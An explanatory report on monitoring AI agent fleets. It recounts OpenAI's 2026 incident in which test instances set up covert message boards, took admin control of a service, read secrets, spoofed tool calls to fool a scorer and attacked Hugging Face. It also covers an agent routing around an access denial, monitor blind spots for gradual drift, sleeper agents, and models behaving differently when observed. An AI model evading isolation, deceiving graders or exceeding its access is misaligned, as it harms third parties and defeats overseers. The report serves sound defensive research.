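In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of instances through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the instances isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a shared service they used to download software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

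These instances were not serving customers, and OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The incident therefore does not show how well OpenAI's production monitors work, but it shows what signals a large fleet produced and what people did with them. The following timeline comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | What was visible | What happened next |
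|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an instance using the message board, and instances reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to instances using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
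| 4–5 July | Heavy activity made Artifactory fail, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed security testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the instances had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

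The instances first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, almost eight days before the alert of 19 July. Separate activity inside OpenAI's systems triggered that alert, and the responders found the connection to Hugging Face only as they investigated. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

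On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert and the responders correctly identified the message board, but they let the test continue. A more sensitive monitor would have helped little at that point unless its alerts also led the responders to treat the activity as serious. After the failure in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses in Artifactory, but the models still tended to look for ways round their restrictions and had set up a new message board by 8 July.

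The delay after the final alert also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that instances read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened almost three hours after the alert and almost three hours before responders began stopping the test. Detection delay doesn't include this period, so an operator should also measure the time from an alarm to an effective response.

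OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but they look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The report lists the alerts that turned out to matter, but not how many harmless ones the same staff handled that summer. Without that number, nobody can judge how unreasonable the 27 June decision was.

The other failure was that OpenAI's existing monitoring, which used language models to read agents' reasoning, concentrated on internal coding and not on research systems. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the instances breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate reviewer that checks risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace it examined.

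These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested the reviewer on an incident it already understood and gives no false-alarm rate for either system. Paging someone also helps only if they act on it, which OpenAI now addresses with a 30-minute limit for dismissing flags.

### Signals from the group

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a better picture of the group. The investigators examined the messages and about 1,300 traces. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies the risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The traces were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their dataset also lacks a small fraction of the activity, so the counts are approximate.

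The instances sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. That averages about 58 per participating instance, but more than 500 an hour across the group. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 instances had joined and sent more than 1,000 messages. This was more than two days before the first breach of Hugging Face.

The instances had access to Artifactory so that they could download packages, and OpenAI had not intended them to communicate through it. A monitor could have detected this communication without understanding the messages, by counting how many instances each hour left something there for others to read. That count would have risen from almost nothing to dozens in one evening. A message that one instance writes and another retrieves is also more direct evidence of a connection than similar behaviour, because instances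 with the same weights often act alike without any contact.

The choice of baseline would still matter. Instances had been leaving files in Artifactory since at least 20 April and messages since 12 May. A baseline built from May and June would have included the message board, so an operator might have treated its return in July as normal. A rule against communication between isolated instances would have avoided this problem.

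Grouping the instances by task would have made the behaviour easier to detect. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Participation in the board also increased when OpenAI let the models reason for longer. An operator could therefore pay closest attention to instances that have worked for a long time on a task no model has solved.

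OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Instances communicated without authorisation at a fairly constant rate throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the total could have missed this rise. Separate counts for each level of severity would have shown it, if a judge had been rating the traces at the time.

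Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that none of the instances looked suspicious individually and that the danger emerged only at the group level. The evidence supports his second claim better than his first. Wijk and colleagues found instances that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI's action reviewer worked on individual traces and would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A competent reader of single traces would therefore have found plenty to report, though group-level monitoring would have revealed the attack's scale and coordination and perhaps given an earlier warning.

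Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the traces they evaluated contained successfully spoofed tool calls, in which an instance ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. The spoofing was small in scale, and the instances were mainly trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be true if an intact log accurately recorded a misleading command. System-level records like Sysdig's could help expose differences between the command shown and the command run.

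### Access to Medicare's website

From 23 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further incidents, in which its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. One involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI had asked the agent to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. When the agent was denied access by one route, it tried another.

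Arora argues that the monitoring system should have treated this sequence as a red flag. By March, OpenAI's coding monitor had caught a similar sequence, in which an agent tried to get around an "Access is denied" error, so a language model can recognise the pattern if it receives the trace. But agents often find legitimate alternatives after a refusal, as with the parcel-tracking tool described earlier. If agents tried another route after a refusal in 1% of the marketplace's conversations, flagging each case would produce 5,000 alarms an hour, far too many for people to review.

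The sequence would work better as a score in the first layer, which uses little compute. A language model would then compare the second route with the agent's instructions, which is possible only if the operator has written down what the agent may do. Arora likewise says that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against.

Late detection is expensive. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. To find out what happened, it is using AI to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day.

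### Statistical forecasts in production

In these accounts, no operator reports results for a Bayesian state-space model or a forecast of a whole distribution. Google says only that its first layer uses statistical and lightweight machine-learning models. OpenAI's coding monitor relies on a language model, and the alerts before and after the Hugging Face attack came from security tools and a service failure.

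The closest example comes from Salesforce, whose platform other companies use to build agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* is a second-hand summary of a conference talk by two members of its security team. The team could not read customers' prompts for privacy reasons, so it used records of each agent's actions, such as the number of database calls, the share of the data retrieved and how rarely agents used particular fields. The monitor measures how many standard deviations a session lies from the recent baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation, then combines the three measurements.

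The team also tried scoring the complexity of each database query because it thought attackers would write complicated ones. It abandoned the score because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts worked better, but the team still expected a new agent to produce many false alerts for about 14 days, and the pilot took 12 to 24 hours to detect an anomaly.

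The numbers in the talk's title measure workload but not accuracy. The team was still setting up a way to record which alerts were correct, and the summary doesn't include an estimate of missed abuse.

A calibrated distribution could improve on a threshold in standard deviations. In the fleet that averages 10 tool calls per session with Poisson variation, about 0.35% of ordinary sessions lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution. At 500,000 sessions an hour, an operator who assumed a normal distribution would expect about 700 flagged sessions an hour and get about 1,700.

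Operators could use records they already have to test whether this improvement would catch more faults in a real fleet. They could run both methods on the same past traces, let each pass the same number of sessions to the language model, and count the confirmed faults. Google says it is working on a way for customers to check their own detectors against past traffic.

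## Telling legitimate learning from slow, harmful drift

Salesforce's monitor compares each session with recent behaviour, so its standard of what is normal changes as the fleet's behaviour changes. An operator could instead keep using the standard set at launch. The choice matters most for gradual change, because instances can both learn and go wrong gradually.

### Fixed and adaptive baselines

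A fixed baseline always describes the same reference period, such as the first month after launch. An adaptive baseline describes a rolling window, such as the latest month, so newer behaviour replaces older behaviour.

Instances often depart from a fixed baseline without any fault. One with memory learns that a supplier now delivers on Saturdays, and one with a new parcel-tracking tool makes fewer database queries. The way people use instances also changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. According to The Decoder, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. A fixed limit at the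 old 99.9th percentile would have flagged more and more sessions even if nothing was wrong. In another study, covering seven months, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half as users moved towards running code and analysing data.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends adaptive baselines, warning that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data for each agent and then keep updating the baseline, using a window of a week for agents under active development and a month or longer for stable ones. It gives no data to support these window lengths.

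AWS also expects this kind of monitoring to catch gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising escalation rate (the share of conversations that an agent hands to a person), but the two aims conflict. Suppose the marketplace's escalation rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. After a year it has doubled, but only a comparison with the rate at launch shows the whole rise. Each week is just 0.1 points above the last, a difference that an ordinary busy week could produce.

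### Harm from ordinary learning

Slow, harmful drift can develop without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of programming tasks and store the strategies it learned. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed and nobody had planted anything in its memory. In another experiment, models retrained themselves on tasks they had generated, and their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps.

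*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) attributes one form of this drift to agents that store highly rated interactions and later generalise from them too broadly. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them unasked. They wrote 40 test cases with similar histories in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good ratings over the one that served the user or the company. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often deployed agents go wrong.

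At the marketplace, this habit would make refunds rise slowly. Refunds would also rise slowly if the instances were correctly learning a more generous returns policy, and the refund counts could look the same in both cases.

### One trajectory for a whole system

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared fixed and adaptive baselines for agents that learn from one another. Their monitor uses the perspective space, the map on which agents that answer alike lie close together, and reduces it to one score per date:

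1. Place every agent at every date on the same map.
2. For each pair of dates, measure how much the whole cloud of agents differs between them.
3. Place the dates along a line so that the distances between them match those differences as closely as possible. Each date's position on the line is its score, Sₜ.

If the marketplace's instances spend March learning a new returns policy, the clouds for 1 and 31 March differ more than those for 1 and 2 March, so the dates spread out along the line. The sequence of these positions is the system's trajectory, which Helm and colleagues call the iso-mirror.

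They then apply a Shewhart chart to the trajectory, with these control limits:

μ̂ₜ ± kσ̂ₜ

Here μ̂ₜ and σ̂ₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a reference window, and k sets how far a score can deviate before it triggers an alarm. The window is an early calibration period for a fixed baseline and the latest w scores for an adaptive one.

In their experiments, Helm and colleagues placed all the dates on the line together, so each score depended partly on later data. A live monitor doesn't have later data, so it would have to fix the line using a reference period. They point out that an agent already misbehaving in that period would distort the measure used to judge it later.

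### The five-agent simulation

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that used GPT-4o mini to answer 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers. The other ten had answers that, like the weather, could change, each with a 4% probability per step. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and could learn the rest only from the others, so at every step it asked another agent, chosen at random, five questions.

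The agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. Those that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, while those that favoured recent answers did much better. But this learning also shifted the system's score, so a chart with fixed limits, calibrated on steps 100 to 300, repeatedly raised alarms when nothing was wrong. A chart with limits based on the latest 200 scores raised few alarms.

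Next, the researchers added a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set time and then turns harmful. From step 400, one of the five agents began to give the others a fixed phrase instead of an answer, eventually 75% of the time. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when the change was abrupt, but when it was gradual, the chart's limits moved with the score, which mostly stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the abrupt change but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

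To measure how often the chart detects such changes, Helm and colleagues simulated three conditions 100 times each: no harmful agent, a harmful change over 100 steps, and a harmful change over 800 steps. Both changes peaked at 75%. The fast change produced a sharp rise in alarms whether the limits were two, three or five standard deviations wide. The slow change produced fewer alarms than the fast one at every width, and at five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no change, though this last result is weak evidence because limits that wide would miss most things.

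### Simulations without a language model

The 100-run comparison used a simple program, or proxy, in place of a language model, because several hundred simulations with a language model would have cost too much. The proxy gives the stored answer if it finds one and otherwise replies "I don't know". If it retrieves the harmful phrase for the question, it repeats the phrase 80% of the time, roughly as often as the real agents did. Helm and colleagues found that simulations with the proxy developed similarly to those with a language model. But the proxy cannot recognise a strange answer as suspect or check it elsewhere, as a more capable agent might.

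The proxy also allowed much larger simulations, with 100 to 100,000 agents over 2,000 steps. For each configuration, Helm and colleagues compared 30 runs that included slowly changing harmful agents with 30 that did not. In the larger systems, the monitor questioned a fixed panel of 100 agents, at least one of which was harmful.

In one configuration, 100 harmful agents among 100,000 left the set phrase in the memories of 57% of the others. The adaptive chart raised alarms 0.65 times as often as in the runs without harmful agents. In four other configurations, more than half of the ordinary agents were also affected and alarms did not increase.

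Other configurations gave different results. With 50 questions instead of 500, a single harmful agent reached every other agent, but in systems of 1,000 or more agents the alarm rate rose by a statistically significant factor of 1.4 to 1.8. When only ten agents were harmful and each agent had few contacts, the phrase reached every ordinary agent in a system of 100 but only 1% of them in a system of 100,000.

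Several comparisons rest on very few alarms. In some configurations, the chart raised between one and four alarms in 4,800 checks with harmful agents present and at most one without them. If the scores had been independent and normally distributed, chance would have produced about 13. Alarm counts this low provide little evidence about how hard it is to distinguish slow harm from no harm.

### Why an adaptive chart can miss gradual change

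The theoretical argument has four steps:

1. After a lasting shift, every new score that enters the reference window replaces an older one. After w steps, the window contains only shifted scores.
2. The chart considers only how far the latest score lies from the window's mean, in units of the window's standard deviation. If every score has shifted by the same amount, δ, the shift cancels out:

   [(Sₜ + δ) − (μ̂ₜ + δ)] / σ̂ₜ = (Sₜ − μ̂ₜ) / σ̂ₜ

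3. The alarm rate therefore returns to its normal level after w steps, even though the shift persists. The chart can detect the shift only while the window still contains older scores.
4. If a change is gradual enough, the shift within any one window is small compared with the noise. The alarm rate then stays close to normal throughout, while the small shifts add up.

The chart stops flagging large, sudden shifts even sooner than the third step implies. A window that contains scores from before and after a jump has a larger standard deviation, which widens the limits. With limits of three standard deviations, the chart stops flagging even an enormous jump once about a tenth of the scores in the window come from after it (about 20 in a window of 200). In their calculation for this period, Helm and colleagues account for the moving mean but treat the standard deviation as unchanged. Leaving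 flagged scores out of the window, as the retry monitor does with outliers, keeps a sudden shift visible for longer. It does not help with a gradual change, which may never produce a flagged score.

The same problem affects a cusum if its reference comes from recent data.

### What the theorems prove

Helm and colleagues prove the third step for independent scores that all shift by the same amount. They prove the fourth only up to a maximum total shift, under additional assumptions and with enough harmful agents to make the result reliable. That theorem shows that some undetected change is possible, but it doesn't show that such changes are common.

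A second theorem sets out what they call the learning-security trade-off. It names two desirable properties, raising no extra alarms when agents learn legitimately and detecting harmful drift, and asserts that adaptive charts have only the first and fixed charts only the second. The proof covers the two failures. Adaptive charts can miss gradual harm, as the first theorem shows, and fixed charts raise false alarms when legitimate learning moves the score past their limits. (The paper puts the probability of such an alarm near 100% for any shift beyond the limit. For a shift only just beyond it, the probability is about 50% per check, still almost 200 times the normal rate for limits of three standard deviations.)

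The proof does not establish the two successes, and both have limits. An adaptive chart would raise extra alarms after a sudden legitimate change, such as a new model version. A fixed chart would miss harm too small to cross its limits, or harm on topics its questions don't cover. The researchers tested only the adaptive chart against the harmful agent. The two charts therefore differ in how they respond to the speed and size of a change, and neither measures whether the change is legitimate.

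The most questionable assumption is that the scores are stationary, meaning that they follow the same statistical pattern at all times when nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues also assume that the scores are independent, and they acknowledge that neither their simulation nor real systems meet these conditions. If the scores were stationary, a fixed baseline would work well, so the proof that adaptive charts fail applies to a system that does not need them. Helm and colleagues say that their results extend to scores with limited dependence on one another, but a system whose average keeps moving needs a further argument. The window absorbs a shift whether or not the scores are stationary, so the assumption casts more doubt on the exact alarm rates than on the warning about adaptive charts.

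The theorem also assumes that a given amount of harmful influence has a similar total effect however thinly it is spread over time. That may be false for agents that correct their mistakes. If new, correct answers steadily replace bad ones, a faint enough influence would fade instead of accumulating. The partial recovery after the abrupt change suggests some correction took place. But the harmful phrase also spread from agent to agent, which could sustain a weak influence. Helm and colleagues state this condition without deriving it from the agents' behaviour, so an operator would have to measure which effect is stronger in its own fleet.

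### Keeping an older reference

One remedy is to delay the entry of recent data into the baseline. Disease surveillance systems do this because an outbreak can otherwise raise the standard used to detect it. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes two widely used algorithms, C1 and C2. C1 compares today's cases with the previous seven days, while C2 leaves a gap of two days before its seven-day baseline. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formula for C2:

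C2 = (today's count − mean of days t−9 to t−3) / standard deviation of the same days

With C1, even a very large jump that persists scores only about 2.3 standard deviations on its second day, below the usual alarm level of three. C2 leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the day being tested, so the baseline excludes the jump for its first three days. This gives people more time to notice a sudden change, but a gradual one still enters the baseline, two days later than with C1.

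Another remedy is to keep a slow baseline alongside a fast one. *LUNAR* (2020), a paper on data streams, describes such a method by Bach and Maloof. A "stable" model learns from all the data so far, and a "reactive" model learns only from a recent window. If the reactive model is often right where the stable one is wrong, the method treats this as a change in conditions and replaces the stable model with the reactive one.

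This pairing would help with the marketplace's rising escalation rate. After a year, the latest week would be about 2.6 points above the yearly average but only 0.1 points above the previous week. But the marketplace should not copy the automatic replacement, which would turn a bad habit into the new standard. Bach and Maloof's method can also check its predictions against true outcomes, whereas comparing two baselines for an agent's behaviour shows only that they differ, so someone still has to find out why.

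### Questions with known answers

Fixed probe questions give operators a constant reference. In the five-agent simulation, the other agents' accuracy fell as the slow change progressed, even though the adaptive chart raised few alarms. An operator who knew the right answers could have seen the decline directly, without estimating what was normal.

The marketplace could therefore divide its probes into two groups. Some, such as whether to give a customer's address to a stranger, have answers that should never change, so a fixed limit suits them. Others, such as how long returns take, have answers that should follow company policy, so staff would update the expected answer whenever the policy changed. This avoids the trade-off for behaviour the operator can specify in advance, provided that instances answer probes as they would answer customers.

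Where no right answer exists, an operator can add control questions, like the candy questions Bridgeford and Helm asked their simulated politicians. The operator can then treat movement as a possible fault only when it exceeds the movement on the controls.

Both uses depend on the choice of questions. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for coding agents that compares users' prompts with fixed reference texts. The paper found that the choice of texts affected accuracy more than the choice of embedding model or the way of combining the comparisons.

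### Records of approved changes

AWS recommends matching anomalies to deployment events, so that if behaviour shifts on the day of a prompt edit, the edit is an obvious possible cause. This match does not show that the new behaviour is acceptable, and a series of approved changes can produce harmful drift.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They judge each update by the software's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They treat an update as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one improves.

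In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before, but 20 such updates would lower both measures by 12.5 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version consistently let quality decline. Policies that required each proposal to be acceptable against every earlier approved version limited the decline.

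Comparing proposals only with the first version also worked poorly. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a time and then alternately declined and improved. The first version had become so easy to beat that this policy approved almost everything, and it had the worst results. The policy that used only the last approved version had the best average quality in this test, so the stricter policies' protection can reduce average quality.

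An adaptive baseline that updates monthly resembles the policy that uses only the last approved version as its reference, except that nobody approves the updates. The marketplace could have staff approve each new baseline and compare it with all earlier ones. Feng and colleagues mostly assume a stable patient population, and they warn that error control becomes extremely difficult if the ranking of versions changes often. Their policies also cover discrete updates, whereas an instance with memory changes between releases, so a complete record would have to include what each instance has learned.

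### Whether every monitor faces the trade-off

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate learning and detect harmful drift from every possible adversary. They have not proved this, or the companion idea that some suitable monitor exists for each particular pattern of slow harm. Their theorems cover only charts with a fixed or rolling baseline, but the conjecture applies to all monitors, including those that can also use known answers, approval records or an instance's memory.

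The conjecture also depends on what the adversary can do. In an earlier paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved that, for a self-updating detector, external constraints such as a cap on one party's share of the data can strictly limit how far that party can move the baseline.

Helm and colleagues' monitor uses only questions and answers. They suggest that reasoning traces, tool calls or records of memory writes might reveal harm earlier, but they expect the trade-off to remain and call the question open. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes one such signal. It aims to estimate, while an agent is running, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour.

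This kind of evidence could distinguish cases that no baseline can. Suppose two marketplace instances both raise their refund rates from 4% to 6% in the same month, with identical scores. The first is drawing on a memory of the revised returns policy, and the second on a memory that customers who got refunds left good ratings. A reviewer who can see those memories can accept the first change and reverse the second, if the memory log is complete and the policy is genuine.

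## Monitoring systems that respond to being observed

Every method described so far relies on the assumption that monitoring does not change behaviour. The two instances with rising refund rates, for example, would have behaved the same way without monitoring. Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by monitoring, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect in humans. When reactivity is possible, a low score may mean that the fleet is behaving well, or only that it appears to behave well where it is measured.

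### Three routes to reactivity

Training can reward a model for low monitor scores. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a judge flags its written reasoning for planning improper refunds. The number of flags falls, but the model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer planning such refunds or by no longer writing the plans down. If it learns to leave the plans out, it can keep doing so after deployment without knowing whether anyone is monitoring it.

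A model can also detect monitoring from cues in its context. Training data contain many descriptions of tests, logging and oversight, so a mention of a reviewer in the prompt may make a reply more cautious or formal. A learned association between such cues and cautious or formal text is enough to cause this, even if the model has no goal.

To choose strategically, a model must also have a goal that conflicts with the rules, some belief about whether anyone would notice a violation, and the ability to act on both. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, call this scheming: the system behaves as its developers intend while it believes they are training or testing it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not.

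Ordinary drift in an AI instance's behaviour does not depend on monitoring. An instance that learns about a supplier's Saturday deliveries will mention them in both monitored and unmonitored conversations. Similarly, load and lubrication determine how fast an aircraft gearbox wears, and reading its vibration sensor more often neither slows nor hides the wear. An engineer can therefore test a detector on worn gearboxes in a workshop and expect similar results in flight.

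The table shows what would happen if an operator removed every sign of monitoring but went on recording.

| Source of the change | Effect of removing the signs |
|---|---|
| Wear in a gearbox | None |
| Ordinary drift | None |
| Training that rewarded low scores | None, and the scores may understate faults both before and after |
| Recognition from context | Behaviour changes, even where nothing is at stake |
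| Strategic choice | Behaviour changes where the goal and the rules conflict |

### How a monitoring rule changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general framework for forecasts that influence what they forecast. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an operator uses the rule θ. For a monitor, θ could be a forecast or an alarm threshold. The expected loss of the rule, which they call its performative risk, is:

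PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

Z is an observation and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared forecast error. The rule appears twice because changing it alters both the loss on each observation and the observations themselves. In this framework, the rule alone determines the distribution of the data, whereas drift can have any cause.

Suppose the marketplace forecasts the percentage of conversations that will break a rule, reviews more conversations when the forecast is high, and mentions the level of review in its prompts. The instances respond by breaking the rule less often:

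actual rate = 6% − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 6% produces an actual rate of 3%. If the marketplace keeps using the latest rate as its next forecast, the rate rises to 4.5%, falls to 3.75%, and eventually settles at 4%. At that point the forecast matches the outcome it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability.

A forecast of 4% would pass the calibration checks described earlier, even though the rate without any review would be 6%. Passing these checks shows only that the forecast fits behaviour under the current monitoring.

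Repeated refitting converges only if the response is mild. If each additional point in the forecast lowered the actual rate by more than a point, each new forecast would be further from the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to the rule and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If any of these conditions fails, it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any continually updated method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule.

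A stable rule can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for a stable point converge on the rule with the highest performative risk. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which finds patterns in the data, from steering, which changes the data. If operators judge a monitor by its forecast errors, it could score well through steering, by making the fleet more predictable but no safer.

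Performative prediction describes how data respond to a rule but does not require a reason for the response. Inspection games provide a reason when the response is a strategic choice. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses a version in which an inspector loses k by inspecting and earns a reward r for finding a violation. A violator gains g but incurs a penalty p if caught.

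If violations were certain, the inspector would always inspect. Constant inspection would end the violations, the inspector would then stop, and the violations would return. Neither side can settle on a fixed action, so in equilibrium each acts at random with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. With x as the probability of a violation and y as the probability of an inspection:

xr − k = 0, so x = k/r

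g − yp = 0, so y = g/p

If a review costs the marketplace $5 and finding a violation is worth $100, the equilibrium violation rate is 5%. Doubling the penalty doesn't change this rate, because the marketplace then reviews half as often. Halving the cost of a review lowers the rate to 2.5%.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses inspections that can miss a violation. If each inspection in the marketplace example catches 20% of violations, the expected reward and penalty both fall to a fifth of their original values, so the violation rate rises to 25% and the inspection rate must be five times as high. If the gain from a violation exceeds a fifth of the penalty, even inspecting every session would not deter violations.

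An inspector can do better by committing to a random plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that the inspectee then acts legally as long as inspections remain. The marketplace could set its audit rate slightly above g/p in software and keep it there even after months of audits that find nothing.

Nobody knows the values of g and p for an AI instance, or whether it has any equivalent of them. The game also assumes that players calculate their best response, so it does not describe a model that just writes more carefully after seeing the word "audit". *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) models one inspector and many interacting inspectees, which is closer to a fleet. But instances that share weights may all make the same choice at the same time, and catching one could lead the operator to correct them all.

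### The argument from silence

An operator whose monitor has raised no alarms may conclude that the fleet has not misbehaved. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The monitor covered the sessions in which misbehaviour would have occurred.
2. Misbehaviour would have left evidence in the data that the monitor reads.
3. The monitor would have flagged that evidence about as often as it did in tests.
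4. Someone would have treated the flag as an alarm.

The attack on Hugging Face came from systems outside OpenAI's main monitoring, which broke the first premise. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, which broke the fourth. Both failures could also happen when monitoring gearboxes.

If a system responds to being observed, its misbehaviour can coincide with gaps in monitoring. An unmonitored 0.1% of traffic, which would matter little if faults were spread evenly, matters a great deal if they are concentrated there. Similarly, a detection rate measured on planted faults applies to real faults only if they are equally easy to detect.

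Suppose the operator starts with a 5% probability that the fleet has a serious fault, and the monitor never raises false alarms. If the monitor would detect such a fault with probability d, Bayes' rule gives:

P(fault | no alarm) = 0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95]

If a monitor detects 95% of faults, the absence of an alert reduces the probability of a fault from 5% to 0.3%. If the system behaves differently when observed and detection falls to 20%, the absence of an alert reduces that probability only to 4.0%.

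An operator may not know which case applies. If the two are equally likely, the probability of a fault after silence is 2.2%, and about 94% of that comes from the poor-detection case. Any fault still present after a long silence is therefore probably one that the monitor is bad at detecting.

A longer period without alarms is not necessarily stronger evidence that there is no fault. If the monitor had an independent 20% chance of detecting the fault each month, a year without alarms would lower the probability of a fault to about 0.4%. But if the monitor reliably catches one-fifth of such faults and never catches the others, the probability stays at 4.0% no matter how long the period without alarms lasts.

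Redwood Research similarly argues that if models often recognise a safety audit and can conceal misalignment when they do, auditors should not expect to catch even a consistently misaligned model. A clean result would then be weak evidence of alignment.

If monitoring covers every session and deters every violation, an absence of alerts accurately reflects the fleet's good behaviour. It does not show that the fleet would behave as well without the monitor. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) warns that if good behaviour depends mainly on a belief about monitoring, it will occur only where the model holds that belief. A model that mistakenly believes nobody is monitoring it could then misbehave.

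### Evaluation awareness and monitorability

Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by counting how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported results from an experimental training run that was part of the development of OpenAI's o3 model. During the run, the share of samples from alignment tests in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

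The run rewarded capability and included no alignment tests or safety training. On capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall, so the rise in awareness did not by itself make the model look safer.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts from a set of 746 came from tests or deployment. The models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random deployment transcript between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each commercial model family, the newest release did best.

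This measures what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues deliberately do not measure how often models raise the question themselves or act on the answer. The result also depends on which model wrote the deployment transcripts, which explained about 11% of the variation in answers when ideally it would explain none.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can underestimate how often it recognises a test, because it may not say so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats such counts as a lower bound. According to Forkast, Apollo found mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of those it recognises.

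OpenAI tested o3 in a scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or may have just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to tell which.

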